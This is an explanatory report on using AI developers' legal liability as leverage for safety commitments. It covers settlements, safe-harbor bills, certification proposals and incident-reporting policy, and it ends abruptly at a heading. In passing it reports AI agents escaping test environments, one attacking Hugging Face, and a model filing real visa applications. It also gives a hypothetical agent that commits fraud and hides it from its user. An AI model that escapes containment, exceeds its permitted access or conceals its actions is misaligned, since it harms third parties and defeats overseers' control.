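# Using AI developers' legal liability as leverage for safety commitments

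## What is traded: legal claims, relief and safety conditions

An AI company that loses in court can owe money or have to change how it operates. Its liability exposure is the total it might have to pay or give up if the present and foreseeable legal claims against it succeeded. For frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, that exposure includes copyright suits, suits over harm to users and claims that might follow a future disaster. Governments could use this exposure as leverage by giving up, limiting or delaying some of the claims if developers accept duties of safety or openness in return.

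In a simple version of the bargain, a state sues a developer, alleging that its chatbot harmed teenagers. The developer agrees to test each new model for that danger before release, publish reports on the results and accept a monitor, an outside firm that checks whether it complies. The state then drops the suit and gives up the chance of a larger award at trial, while the developer gives up some freedom over how it releases products.

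States have a reason to give something up in exchange for promises of this kind, because a request is not binding. According to the State of Connecticut, a bipartisan coalition of attorneys general wrote to thirteen companies in December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, asking for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. The letter did not oblige the companies to comply. Voluntary measures can also be reversed. When the chatbot company Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, forty attorneys general warned that a buyer could remove the company's limits on minors' accounts, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

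### Who holds the claims

Private plaintiffs hold the widest variety of claims. They include users, bereaved families, copyright owners and strangers injured by an AI system, and they mostly sue for compensation. State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states, sue on behalf of the public. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reviews eight complaints against OpenAI by attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs.

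The remedies differ too. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, also against OpenAI, lists the state's main remedies in its title. Abatement is an order to remove a danger to the public, an injunction is an order to do or stop doing something, and civil penalties are fines that don't require a criminal conviction.

Federal agencies enforce the statutes Congress assigns them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for instance, polices deceptive business practices and children's online privacy. State or federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

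As a rule, none of these claimants can sign away another's claim. An attorney general's settlement does not end a family's wrongful-death suit, and an agreement with one state does not stop another state from suing.

A legislature usually holds none of these claims, but it writes much of the law that determines whether they exist. Judges developed most of the American law on accidental harm, and statutes can modify or displace it (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*). A legislature can therefore shrink a stranger's claim without the stranger's consent, or enlarge it. In October 2026, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

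Congress can also preempt state law, meaning that federal law displaces it. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft under which large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, for three years states could neither make nor enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models". That wording plainly covers AI statutes. It is less clear whether it would also block ordinary negligence suits, which would make a large difference to developers' liability.

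### What a claimant has to prove, and what it can win

Most suits over injury fall under tort law, which lets people sue those who wrongfully harm them. Its default standard is negligence, under which a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Courts look to expert opinion, industry custom and safety statutes to decide what reasonable care required.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took due care. Courts reserve this mainly for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and are slow to add others. In the Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

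Product liability covers harm from defective products and combines strict liability with negligence-like rules, in a mix that varies by state. As of 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software counts as a product. The most common answer was that it does not, unless it comes inside a physical object.

Two kinds of award can exceed a plaintiff's measured loss. Statutory damages are sums that a statute sets in advance, often per violation, so the plaintiff need not prove the size of the loss. US copyright law sets an amount for each infringed work, so damages can be very large when a training set contains many such works. Punitive damages are added to punish and deter especially reckless or malicious conduct.

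### Three forms of trade

A government can settle claims already made, hold back from using a power, or pass a statute that limits claims nobody has yet brought.

| | Settling claims already made | Forbearance by an agency or prosecutor | Statute limiting future claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gives up what** | The claimant gives up its suit; the company pays, changes its conduct, or both | The official holds back a power; the company accepts conditions | Future victims lose some rights to sue; the company meets a standard |
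| **Who signs** | The claimant and the company, often with a judge's approval | The official and the company | The legislature and the governor or president; no company has to sign |
| **Who can undo it** | The parties together, or a court that modifies its order | The official, if the company breaks the terms; otherwise as the agreement provides | The legislature, or Congress where the statute is a state's |
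| **Who enforces it** | The claimant, through the court | The same official, who may have to go to court | A court, when a victim sues and the company invokes the protection |

The central term of a settlement is usually a release, a binding promise by the claimant not to pursue the claim again. In return, the company agrees to payment and to injunctive terms, which govern its conduct. To make a breach carry penalties, the parties can ask a court to enter these terms as a consent decree, or an agency to enter them as a consent order. They can also add a snap-back clause, which restores the original claims if the company breaks the agreement. Without one, a claimant that has released its claims can enforce only the terms of the settlement.

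The tobacco settlement of 1998 is the best-known American precedent, but a closer one is Meta's August 2026 settlement with 51 attorneys general over harm to children on its social media platforms. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* sets out the terms. Meta says the settlement and a separate Texas deal total roughly $18 billion, of which about $5.3 billion is contingent on competitors accepting comparable terms. Most of the conduct terms last ten years, and the court keeps the power to enforce and modify them. An independent auditor may see internal documents and raw data, and reports to a committee of at most six attorney general offices. The auditor's engagement ends 120 days after its fifth final report. If those reports are yearly, there will be no auditor for much of the second half of the ten-year term.

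Forbearance leaves the legal power where it was. A regulator or prosecutor chooses not to use it, and keeps it. California's handling of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 is a clear instance. OpenAI was moving its business into a for-profit corporation under the control of its nonprofit parent, and the state's attorney general supervises charitable assets. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) the office undertook not to object. OpenAI in turn represented that:

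- on safety and security matters, directors of the for-profit company would consider only its mission and not shareholders' financial interests;
- a safety committee of the nonprofit could halt the release of a model, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it;
- the company would publish a report on its mission every year, and its senior managers would meet the attorney general's staff quarterly.

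The agreement contains no release. The attorney general "expressly reserves all rights and waives none", and a separate clause limits the terms to this one transaction. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the same office sued OpenAI in November 2026, calling it a public nuisance. Because the office had reserved its rights, it could sue without undoing anything agreed in 2025.

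The arrangement is weaker on checking compliance because it provides for no monitor. The attorney general may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review certain corporate changes, such as a sale of control, not safety practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, noted that OpenAI had never publicly said how it interprets the phrase "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell which decisions the committee may block. A threat to oppose a restructuring also gives an official strong leverage before the deal closes but much less afterwards, whatever rights the official has reserved on paper.

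Prosecutors can maintain the threat of prosecution for longer by using a deferred prosecution agreement. They file a criminal charge and drop it later if the company meets the agreement's terms.

Statutes that limit future claims provide either immunity or a safe harbor. Immunity protects a company from a class of claims, with or without conditions. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online platforms from liability for content their users post, is a broad and largely unconditional immunity. A safe harbor protects a company only if it meets stated conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes one that would reduce penalties for companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them.

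Illinois lawmakers have considered a safe harbor for AI catastrophes in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026). A developer that had published a safety protocol and a report on the model would be liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly, which would rule out ordinary negligence claims. The bill defines critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through certain criminal acts by a model with no meaningful human intervention.

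The conditions are less strict than they appear. The protocol must describe how the developer will monitor for critical harm after deployment, but under the bill, protection depends on following the protocol "prior to the release" of the model. A developer that later neglected its monitoring plan could still qualify, unless the neglect was reckless. No agency would check the protocols, so a court would be the first to examine them, in a lawsuit after the harm had occurred.

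Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed SB 3444 and that Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261. The rival bill would require public safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable for certain harms to children. SB 3444 has stalled; the Senate returned it to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page.

### Relief for past conduct and relief for future conduct

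Relief from legal claims can cover what a company has already done or what it may do later. These two kinds of relief have very different effects on how carefully the company behaves.

Suppose a developer is considering a safety test that costs $15 million and would cut the chance of a $2 billion accident from 2% to 1%. If the developer must pay for any accident, the test saves it $20 million in expected damages, so it has a financial reason to run the test. If a state releases $500 million of old claims, the developer benefits whether or not it runs the test, so that reason remains. If a statute instead halves what the developer would owe for a future accident, the test saves only $10 million, which is less than it costs, and the developer no longer has a financial reason to run it.

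A precaution that costs *c* and lowers the probability of an accident from *p*₀ to *p*₁ pays for itself when *c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *D*, where *D* is what the developer would owe for the accident. A release of past claims does not affect this comparison. Protection that removes a share *s* of future liability multiplies the right-hand side by (1 − *s*).

The conditions attached to a safe harbor are its whole purpose, but they complicate its effect on incentives. If the developer owes nothing once it has run the test, and faces an expected $40 million if it has not, it should be willing to spend up to $40 million on the test, which is more than it would spend under full liability. But a second precaution that the statute doesn't require, and that would cut the remaining risk from 1% to 0.5%, is worth nothing to the developer inside the safe harbor, though it was worth $10 million under full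 liability. For this reason, van der Merwe and colleagues warn that conditional shields reduce companies' incentives to go beyond the required minimum and could freeze safety practice at an early stage.

The arithmetic assumes that the developer pays for every accident. Under negligence, it pays only if a court finds that it took too little care. Negligence therefore also sets a standard, but the court applies it after the accident and can consider precautions that no legislator thought of. The arithmetic also assumes that the developer can pay. Liability adds little incentive to prevent a disaster whose damages would exceed everything the company owns, so a shield against those damages weakens its incentive less than their size suggests. Relief for past conduct can also affect future care, because a company that has settled cheaply once may expect to do so again.

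The Meta settlement contains both kinds of relief. Most of it resolves existing claims, but one narrow release covers past, present and future claims under children's privacy law over data that Meta keeps solely to improve its detection and removal of users under 13. Meta's duty to build a prototype detection model within a year depends on that release, because building the model may require data that the law restricts. The release does not cover advertising uses or bind the FTC. Future relief here removed a legal obstacle to a safety measure, which is easier to defend than a general reduction in liability for harm.

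A weakness of releasing a company from liability for past conduct is that the company gets the release at the start but has to keep its safety commitments for years.

### Four views of the bargain

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes a statute under which private bodies, authorized and overseen by government, would certify frontier developers that opt in (Ball, 2025). Certified developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, instead argues for changing tort law so that people can sue AI companies over disasters that were "nearly catastrophic" (AXRP episode 28, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, 2024). The two positions differ on whether a protected company would take more care than its standard requires, and on whether certifiers or courts are better at deciding how much care is enough.

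A third position is that governments should settle their existing suits in exchange for safety terms. On the day of the Meta settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that AI chatbots posed "a comparable concern". Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, took this as a sign of pressure to come. The case for settling depends on whether the claims are large enough to influence a frontier developer, whether the officials who sign can release enough of them to make signing worthwhile, and whether anyone will still enforce the terms several years later.

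Others would have legislatures impose safety duties directly, without releasing developers from legal claims in return. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, so this route may involve a trade too. It also depends on Congress acting, and Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer who sues AI companies, told Axios that Washington was in "complete political gridlock". Certification, settlement and legislation also share the practical difficulty of writing a safety requirement that an outsider can check and that still makes sense after the next few generations of models.

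## The case for legal protection in return for meeting safety standards

Supporters of conditional protection argue that courts set safety standards late and unpredictably, and that developers would accept closer oversight in return for legal certainty. They want that oversight to be voluntary, so they need a reward that persuades companies to join. Ball's certification proposal sets out the argument in the most detail. Bills in California, Illinois and Congress apply the idea in different ways, and in December 2026 the White House told federal agencies to look for ways to ease liability for companies that report cyber incidents.

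### Why supporters distrust the courts

Tort law already covers at least some of the harm AI can do, so if a legislature passes no AI law, courts decide how much care developers must take. They can do so only after someone suffers harm, and they examine only the developer's practices that are relevant to the case. The judge and jury usually know little about AI. Ball adds that most tort suits are dismissed or settled, which leaves other developers without a precedent to follow, and that juries award very different sums for similar harms.

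He also argues that legal uncertainty is harmful in itself. In the 1980s vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and town governments struggled to buy liability insurance, which he blames on unpredictable courts. For AI, he fears that a single bad ruling could set American developers back by well over a month in their competition with China. This part of the case is speculative. Damages cost a company money but don't stop it from training models, so the delay would have to come from an injunction, or from insurers and investors becoming wary.

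Ball's main objection concerns misuse. He compares AI models to telephones and electricity. If a fraudster calls thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. A power company is liable for a fire that starts at a neglected line, but not for what its customers do with the electricity. Tort law normally limits liability to harm that the defendant could reasonably foresee. Ball thinks this limit would give AI developers almost no protection, because people use intelligence in everything they do, so a company that sells it could foresee nearly any misuse. He imagines a spring whose water turns apes into thinking humans, and asks whether the seller of the water should be responsible for everything the drinkers later do.

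The comparison holds only in part. A phone company can't tell a fraudulent call from an ordinary one without listening in, but an AI developer trains the model, can teach it to refuse dangerous requests and often sees the requests as they arrive. Ball himself says that only the developer can take primary responsibility for certain tasks, including monitoring for illicit requests and making models resistant to "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). He also points out that many providers of such basic technologies are heavily regulated. The analogy therefore supports replacing misuse suits with some other form of oversight, but not abolishing them without a replacement.

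Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic and sold mainly to Western customers. If a business using Manus harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the harm. Developers that publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, face a different problem because users can strip out the safeguards and a plaintiff could always point to a closed competitor with tighter control. Ball expects negligence to work much like strict liability for these developers.

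The case for legal protection is meant to persuade developers as well as legislators. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball warns AI companies that defending the status quo is their riskiest course. Even if they defeated every liability bill in all fifty states, only a statute could keep judges from extending strict liability to AI, as they once extended it to manufactured goods without any legislature voting on it.

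The essay describes two compromises. Developers could accept a regulator, either an agency like the Food and Drug Administration or a private body like the one that oversees securities brokers, in exchange for a complete safe harbor or firm limits on liability. Alternatively, companies or a standards body could write best practices, and following them would protect a developer in court. A start-up that disliked the best practices could ignore them, buy insurance and face ordinary liability, which it could not do under a compulsory regulator.

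Hyperdimensional also tentatively suggests a more experimental approach, in which AI systems negotiate a contract for each business customer that divides the risk between customer and developer. Participating developers would gain protection from tort claims. A reader commented on the essay that the central dispute is between a careless developer and an injured stranger, who have no contract with each other. The essay does suggest that contracts could include compensation for third parties, but a stranger would have no say in the amount.

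### How certification would work

The 2025 paper combines private regulators with voluntary membership. Ball distrusts a single government regulator because doctors, lawyers, teachers and other groups whose work AI threatens would all lobby it to restrict the technology. He also expects Congress to underfund it. His steps are as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private regulators. Applicants must show technical and legal competence and independence from the industry.
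2. Each private regulator publishes technical standards for safety and security.
3. A developer that wants protection chooses a regulator, which certifies the developer if it meets the standards and audits it once a year.
4. While the certificate lasts, the developer owes nothing in tort when other people misuse its models.
5. The commission audits the private regulators periodically and decides whether to renew their licenses.

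A federal commission would include officials with expertise in AI, such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and members appointed by Congress and the president. A state's commission could include its attorney general and the heads of its research universities. The commission could investigate private regulators and withdraw their licenses, but Ball would not give it broad power to write rules, for fear that its mission would expand.

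The statute would let private regulators choose their own standards and methods instead of listing tests that a developer must pass. Ball wants several regulators to compete, perhaps with separate bodies for open-weight models or for companies that build agents. His examples of useful safeguards include checking training data for security flaws and giving the government early access to models for national security testing. He would apply oversight to the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because definitions based on a model's size go out of date. Several such definitions missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from additional training after the main training run.

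#### What the shield covers

The protection applies only to tort claims, and only when the harm comes from a user's misuse of a model. Ball would leave these claims alone:

- ordinary corporate claims, such as a fall at the company's offices or an injury to an employee;
- claims over models that the developer was running itself, such as one that escapes from a test and defrauds strangers;
- claims under statutes, including civil rights, consumer protection and environmental law;
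- claims against a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Certification would leave much of a developer's liability in place. In the summer of 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Certification would not have protected OpenAI from a tort suit by Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running the agent. Certified developers could also still face copyright suits and consumer protection suits by attorneys general, because both rest on statutes.

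Suits over chatbots that harm their own users are harder to classify. If a model encourages a depressed teenager to self-harm, the family will blame the product's design, while the developer has a strong incentive to call the conversation misuse. Ball writes mainly about users who injure third parties, and a statute based on his proposal would need to define misuse much more exactly. Otherwise, courts would have to decide case by case what counts as misuse, leaving in place the uncertainty the scheme is supposed to remove.

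#### How a developer loses protection

A private regulator can withdraw protection from a developer that breaks the standards. The commission can also revoke a regulator's license for negligence, such as ignoring violations, and every developer it certified then loses protection at once. Ball intends this to prevent a race to the bottom. If two developers choose the most lenient regulator and one causes a disaster, the other loses its protection too, so both have a reason to avoid lax oversight.

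A commission may be reluctant to use so severe a penalty. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and one regulator might certify most of them. Revoking that regulator's license would punish companies that had kept every rule and expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once. Ball accepts that revocation is a blunt penalty and wants the commission to reserve it for serious misconduct. He does not say whether revocation would revive claims over harm that happened while the certificate was valid. If it would not, claims by victims of the disaster that exposed a bad regulator could still be barred.

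Another difficulty, which Ball acknowledges, is keeping private regulators independent of AI developers. The regulators will need staff who understand frontier models, and many of those people will have worked for the developers or own shares in them. He suggests requiring staff to sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience.

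#### Weaker forms of protection

Ball also describes versions that would leave developers with more liability. A legislature could limit the full safe harbor to incidents below, say, $500 million in property damage or a certain number of deaths. Above that threshold, the developer would have either no protection or a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care, which the plaintiff would have to disprove.

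With no protection above the ceiling, a developer would owe nothing for misuse that caused $490 million of damage but could owe the full amount for misuse that caused $510 million. Both sides would fight over the damage estimate, so Ball says the statute should name a neutral party to assess the damage before any lawsuit begins.

A legislature could also drop the full safe harbor and use the presumption for claims of every size. Ball thinks some developers would then decline to join. They might have good reason, because the plaintiff in an ordinary negligence case must already prove that the defendant was careless. A presumption helps the developer only to the extent that it requires stronger evidence than usual or persuades judges to dismiss weak cases early. Victims would lose much less than under a full safe harbor, but developers would also have less reason to cooperate.

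### The bills and OpenAI's proposal

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, follows a similar design. Under its 2025 text, the attorney general would designate private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and applications. Applicants would have to explain how they would deal with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion and models that act autonomously or escape control. A developer sued over personal injury or property damage could use certification to help show that it had taken reasonable care. This protection is weaker than Ball's full safe harbor, but it isn't confined to misuse.

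Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in Congress in June 2025, is much narrower. It would protect developers from civil claims over errors that an AI product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. The developer would have to publish a model card (a summary of how the model was built and tested) and a specification of how the model should behave. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures and suitable uses, and update that information within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new failure. Recklessness, willful misconduct and fraud would remain grounds for a suit.

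OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House is the least specific proposal. The company proposed a voluntary partnership in which developers would work with the federal government on national security risks. In return, they would receive liability protection, including relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI complained that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. The submission didn't set a standard for participating companies to meet or list the claims that victims could no longer bring.

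Illinois SB 3444, the stalled bill that OpenAI backed, would apply to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Its protection would cover only disasters on the scale described earlier, such as those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people.

| | Who checks the developer | What the developer must do | Claims limited | When protection fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
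| **Ball's proposal** | A licensed private regulator, every year | Meet the regulator's published standards | Tort claims over misuse by users | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence, or loss of certification |
| **California SB 813 (2025 text)** | A private body designated by the attorney general | Obtain certification for the model or application | Injury and property claims, where certification supports a defense of reasonable care | No valid certification at the time of the injury |
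| **RISE Act** | A court, if someone sues | Publish a model card, a specification and guidance for professionals, and keep them current | Civil claims over errors during professional use | Recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud |
| **OpenAI's 2025 proposal** | Federal agencies | Join a voluntary partnership | State rules on frontier-model security; other claims unspecified | Unspecified |
| **Illinois SB 3444** | A court, if someone sues | Publish a protocol and a report, and follow the protocol until release | Negligence claims over the largest disasters | Intent or recklessness |

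SB 3444 protects developers only when the harm is very large, so a developer whose model contributes to ten deaths remains fully liable. Ball's damage ceiling does the opposite, weakening or removing protection when the harm is very large.

The Hyperdimensional essay concedes that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to put such extreme costs out of their minds. This gives some support to the Illinois approach, since it suggests that SB 3444 would sacrifice little deterrence. But it also makes the bill a poor bargain for the state, because managers who barely think about a threat will not do much in return for its removal.

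### The White House and incident reports

The federal executive branch has begun to experiment with a smaller trade, in which a company that reports a security incident gains some legal relief. In October 2026 the White House launched an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the task force is to carry out an accord between the White House and six frontier developers, and Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. Such a body would resemble one of Ball's private regulators, but Ball insists that they be independent of the industry and wants several of them to compete.

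The task force began by threatening AI companies. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had filed 20 visa applications on the department's website. The model was supposed to use a practice form, but that form failed to load and the model found the real one (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The next day the task force announced that AI companies must disclose such incidents and repair the damage, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

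The task force called disclosure a national security obligation, but its statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defense official, to design a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents, which Hoefer notes were voluntary. A developer could reasonably have doubted that it would be penalized for not disclosing an incident.

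By November the task force was also discussing relief from liability, but accounts of its 12 November meeting differ on who would benefit. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website, reported that the task force had urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report critical incidents. The Reuters story in The Express Tribune, which cites an administration spokesperson, describes a discussion of how banks, energy companies and other providers of critical infrastructure could report attacks "without fear of legal consequences". It treats reporting standards for AI developers as a separate item. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026) stressed that Reuters had described possible approaches, not an adopted rule or new legal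 protection. The Reuters version is safer to rely on, partly because Emergent gives the wrong date for the meeting.

A presidential memo dated 7 December then gave agencies 12 months to encourage companies to share information about cyber threats and to propose ways of easing the liability that reporting can bring (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*, citing Bloomberg). A company that reports an incident today therefore has no guarantee of protection under the memo. The policy covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and companies must still fix the weaknesses they report.

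Such a policy could fill a gap that mandatory reporting has left. According to The Express Tribune, AI companies disclosed a series of escapes by their agents in 2026, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, notes that California officials considered the Hugging Face attack too minor to trigger the state's reporting duty. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but EU rules did not require an independent investigation.

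The effect of protecting companies that report incidents depends on what the protection covers. Agencies could promise not to use a company's report against it, but still act on evidence they find elsewhere. The company would then be no worse off for reporting, and people it had harmed would lose little. Agencies could also promise to take no action over the incident itself. A company that expected the news to leak would then have a strong reason to report first, and might escape a penalty it deserved. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) describes the policy in terms that fit either promise.

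In either case, the relief consists mainly of federal agencies holding back their own powers at the president's request. A memo can't cancel a state's lawsuit or a private claim, so protection from those needs a statute. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies that share certain data about cyber threats, but a stopgap measure keeps that protection in place only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An AI developer deciding whether to report its own model's misconduct would also want to know whether the memo covers incidents that a company causes, or only attacks that it suffers.

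### Safety results and published documents

None of these schemes requires a developer to reach a defined level of safety. Such a requirement might be that independent testers, given a fixed number of attempts, fail to get usable help with a biological weapon from the model. Requiring the developer only to run such a test is easier, and requiring only a document explaining how it plans to test is easier still.

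The RISE Act and SB 3444 mostly require developers to publish documents rather than achieve particular results. Under the RISE Act, a developer whose medical model misses one tumor in five could qualify for protection as readily as one whose model misses one in a hundred, if both disclosed their error rates. This is somewhat reasonable, because a doctor can read the documentation and decide not to use the worse model. But people at risk from a chemical attack can't avoid it by reading a safety protocol on a developer's website, so the case for accepting a document in place of a result is much weaker for SB 3444.

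SB 813 and Ball's proposal go further by requiring an outside body to examine developers before they gain protection. That body could require test results, though neither scheme obliges it to set a particular pass mark. Ball suggests that once there is enough data to set sensible targets, lawmakers could judge private regulators by outcomes, such as the number of incidents in which certified companies' models injured people or damaged property. The White House memo calls for information and repairs, regardless of how safe the company was beforehand.

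Proponents answer that a legislature can't choose the right result in advance because AI changes too quickly. A test written into law this year could be trivial or irrelevant in two years. This is why Ball wants to create institutions that can keep revising their standards. OpenAI defended SB 3444 more generally, as a way to reduce the risk of serious harm without a patchwork of state rules. Supporters can also point out that negligence law requires only reasonable care, not a particular result.

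This answer works well for certification if the certifier is strict, but less well for SB 3444. In a negligence suit, the injured person's lawyers can obtain the developer's internal records, question its engineers and argue that a precaution it skipped was cheap and obvious. Under SB 3444, that argument would be useless unless the lawyers could prove recklessness or intent, and no certifier would examine the developer in their place.

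## The case for leaving developers fully liable

Opponents of legal protection argue that a company takes enough care only when it has to pay for the harm it causes. It then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including ones no regulator has thought of. In September 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, used a version of this argument to urge Congress not to exempt AI companies from liability. The main objection is that a company can't pay more than it owns, and the worst AI disasters could cost far more than that.

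### Precautions that no rule requires

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent that has a 3% chance of causing $1 billion of damage to strangers. The developer can take any of four precautions, whose effects add up.

| Precaution | Cost | Cut in the chance of an accident | Expected damage avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the industry's usual tests | $4 million | 1 percentage point | $10 million |
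| Restrict the agent's network access with a method the developer's engineers invented | $3 million | 0.8 points | $8 million |
| Delay the release by three months | $6 million | 0.7 points | $7 million |
| Hire a second outside auditor | $5 million | 0.2 points | $2 million |

A developer that must pay for any accident takes the first three precautions, which lower the chance of an accident to 0.5%. It doesn't hire the auditor, because the auditor would cost more than the damage avoided.

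Suppose a safe harbor protects any developer that runs the usual tests. The developer runs them but skips the other precautions, which no longer save it money. The chance of an accident stays at 2%. Skipping the precautions saves the developer $9 million but exposes strangers to $15 million more in expected damage.

A legislature that knew about the network restriction could add it to the list. But the developer's engineers invented the method, and the developer has a reason to keep quiet about it because a longer list would cost the company money. The legislature could also make the opposite mistake by requiring the second auditor.

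Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, makes this argument against both detailed regulation and systems in which an official approves each product. He adds that regulators need some agreement about how dangerous AI is before they can decide how strict to be, and experts disagree widely. Liability doesn't require that agreement, because the amount a company pays depends on the harm that occurs. But the company does have to judge its own risks fairly well, since a developer that wrongly believes its agent is harmless will skip useful precautions even under full liability.

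Weil thinks liability matters most for people who have no dealings with the developer. A customer unhappy with a chatbot can switch to a competitor. But if an AI agent steals someone's identity, the victim may never have chosen an AI product, and can press for a safer one only by suing.

### Why Weil wants more than negligence

Existing law may not produce the result in the example. Weil argues that negligence cases usually depend on narrow questions. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether a smaller car would have been enough. He expects courts to consider whether AI developers used well-established safety methods, but not whether they should have released the model at all.

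If he is right, a developer that ran the usual tests would probably win a negligence suit even without delaying the release. A safe harbor that required the same tests would weaken the developer's incentives much less than in the table. Negligence law and the safe harbor would still differ over the network restriction, which a plaintiff's lawyer might discover and present as cheap and obvious. But leaving the law alone would secure only part of the benefit in the example, because the full benefit requires strict liability.

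In *Your AI Breaks It?*, a magazine essay from the 2024 debate over a California AI safety bill, Weil asks courts to treat the development of frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. He criticizes Anthropic's proposal that a developer share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of best practices and the shortfall contributed to the catastrophe. Anthropic had itself described AI safety as a young field whose best practices were still being researched. Weil replies that following them may therefore not be enough, and that the responsible choice may sometimes be to hold a model back until better methods exist.

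Strict liability would also partly address Ball's complaint that judges and juries know little about AI. They would no longer have to decide how much testing was reasonable, only whether the model caused the harm and how much the harm cost. Causation could still be hard to prove when a model was one of several tools a criminal used.

A narrower approach appears in Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design. He gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides to send phishing emails and steal identities, and it hides this from the user. Under current law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer had failed to take and that would have stopped the fraud. Under the bill they would have to prove two things:

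- the agent's conduct would have been a tort if a human had done it;
- neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

The developer would then pay. Some torts depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, so the bill lets a court presume that the AI system had the state of mind the court would infer if a human had acted the same way. The developer could try to rebut that presumption.

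Critics of strict liability worry that it would slow innovation. Weil answers that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, developers and their customers will be willing to pay for the damage and carry on. This assumes that developers collect most of the value they create. Suppose a model brings society $10 billion in benefits, of which the developer earns $2 billion, and causes $3 billion in expected harm. Releasing it would leave society $7 billion better off, but a fully liable developer would expect to lose $1 billion by releasing it, and so would keep it off the market. Models used for drug discovery and basic science may well be in this position, since much of their benefit goes to people who never pay the developer.

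### What Anthropic asked for and what Bessent refused

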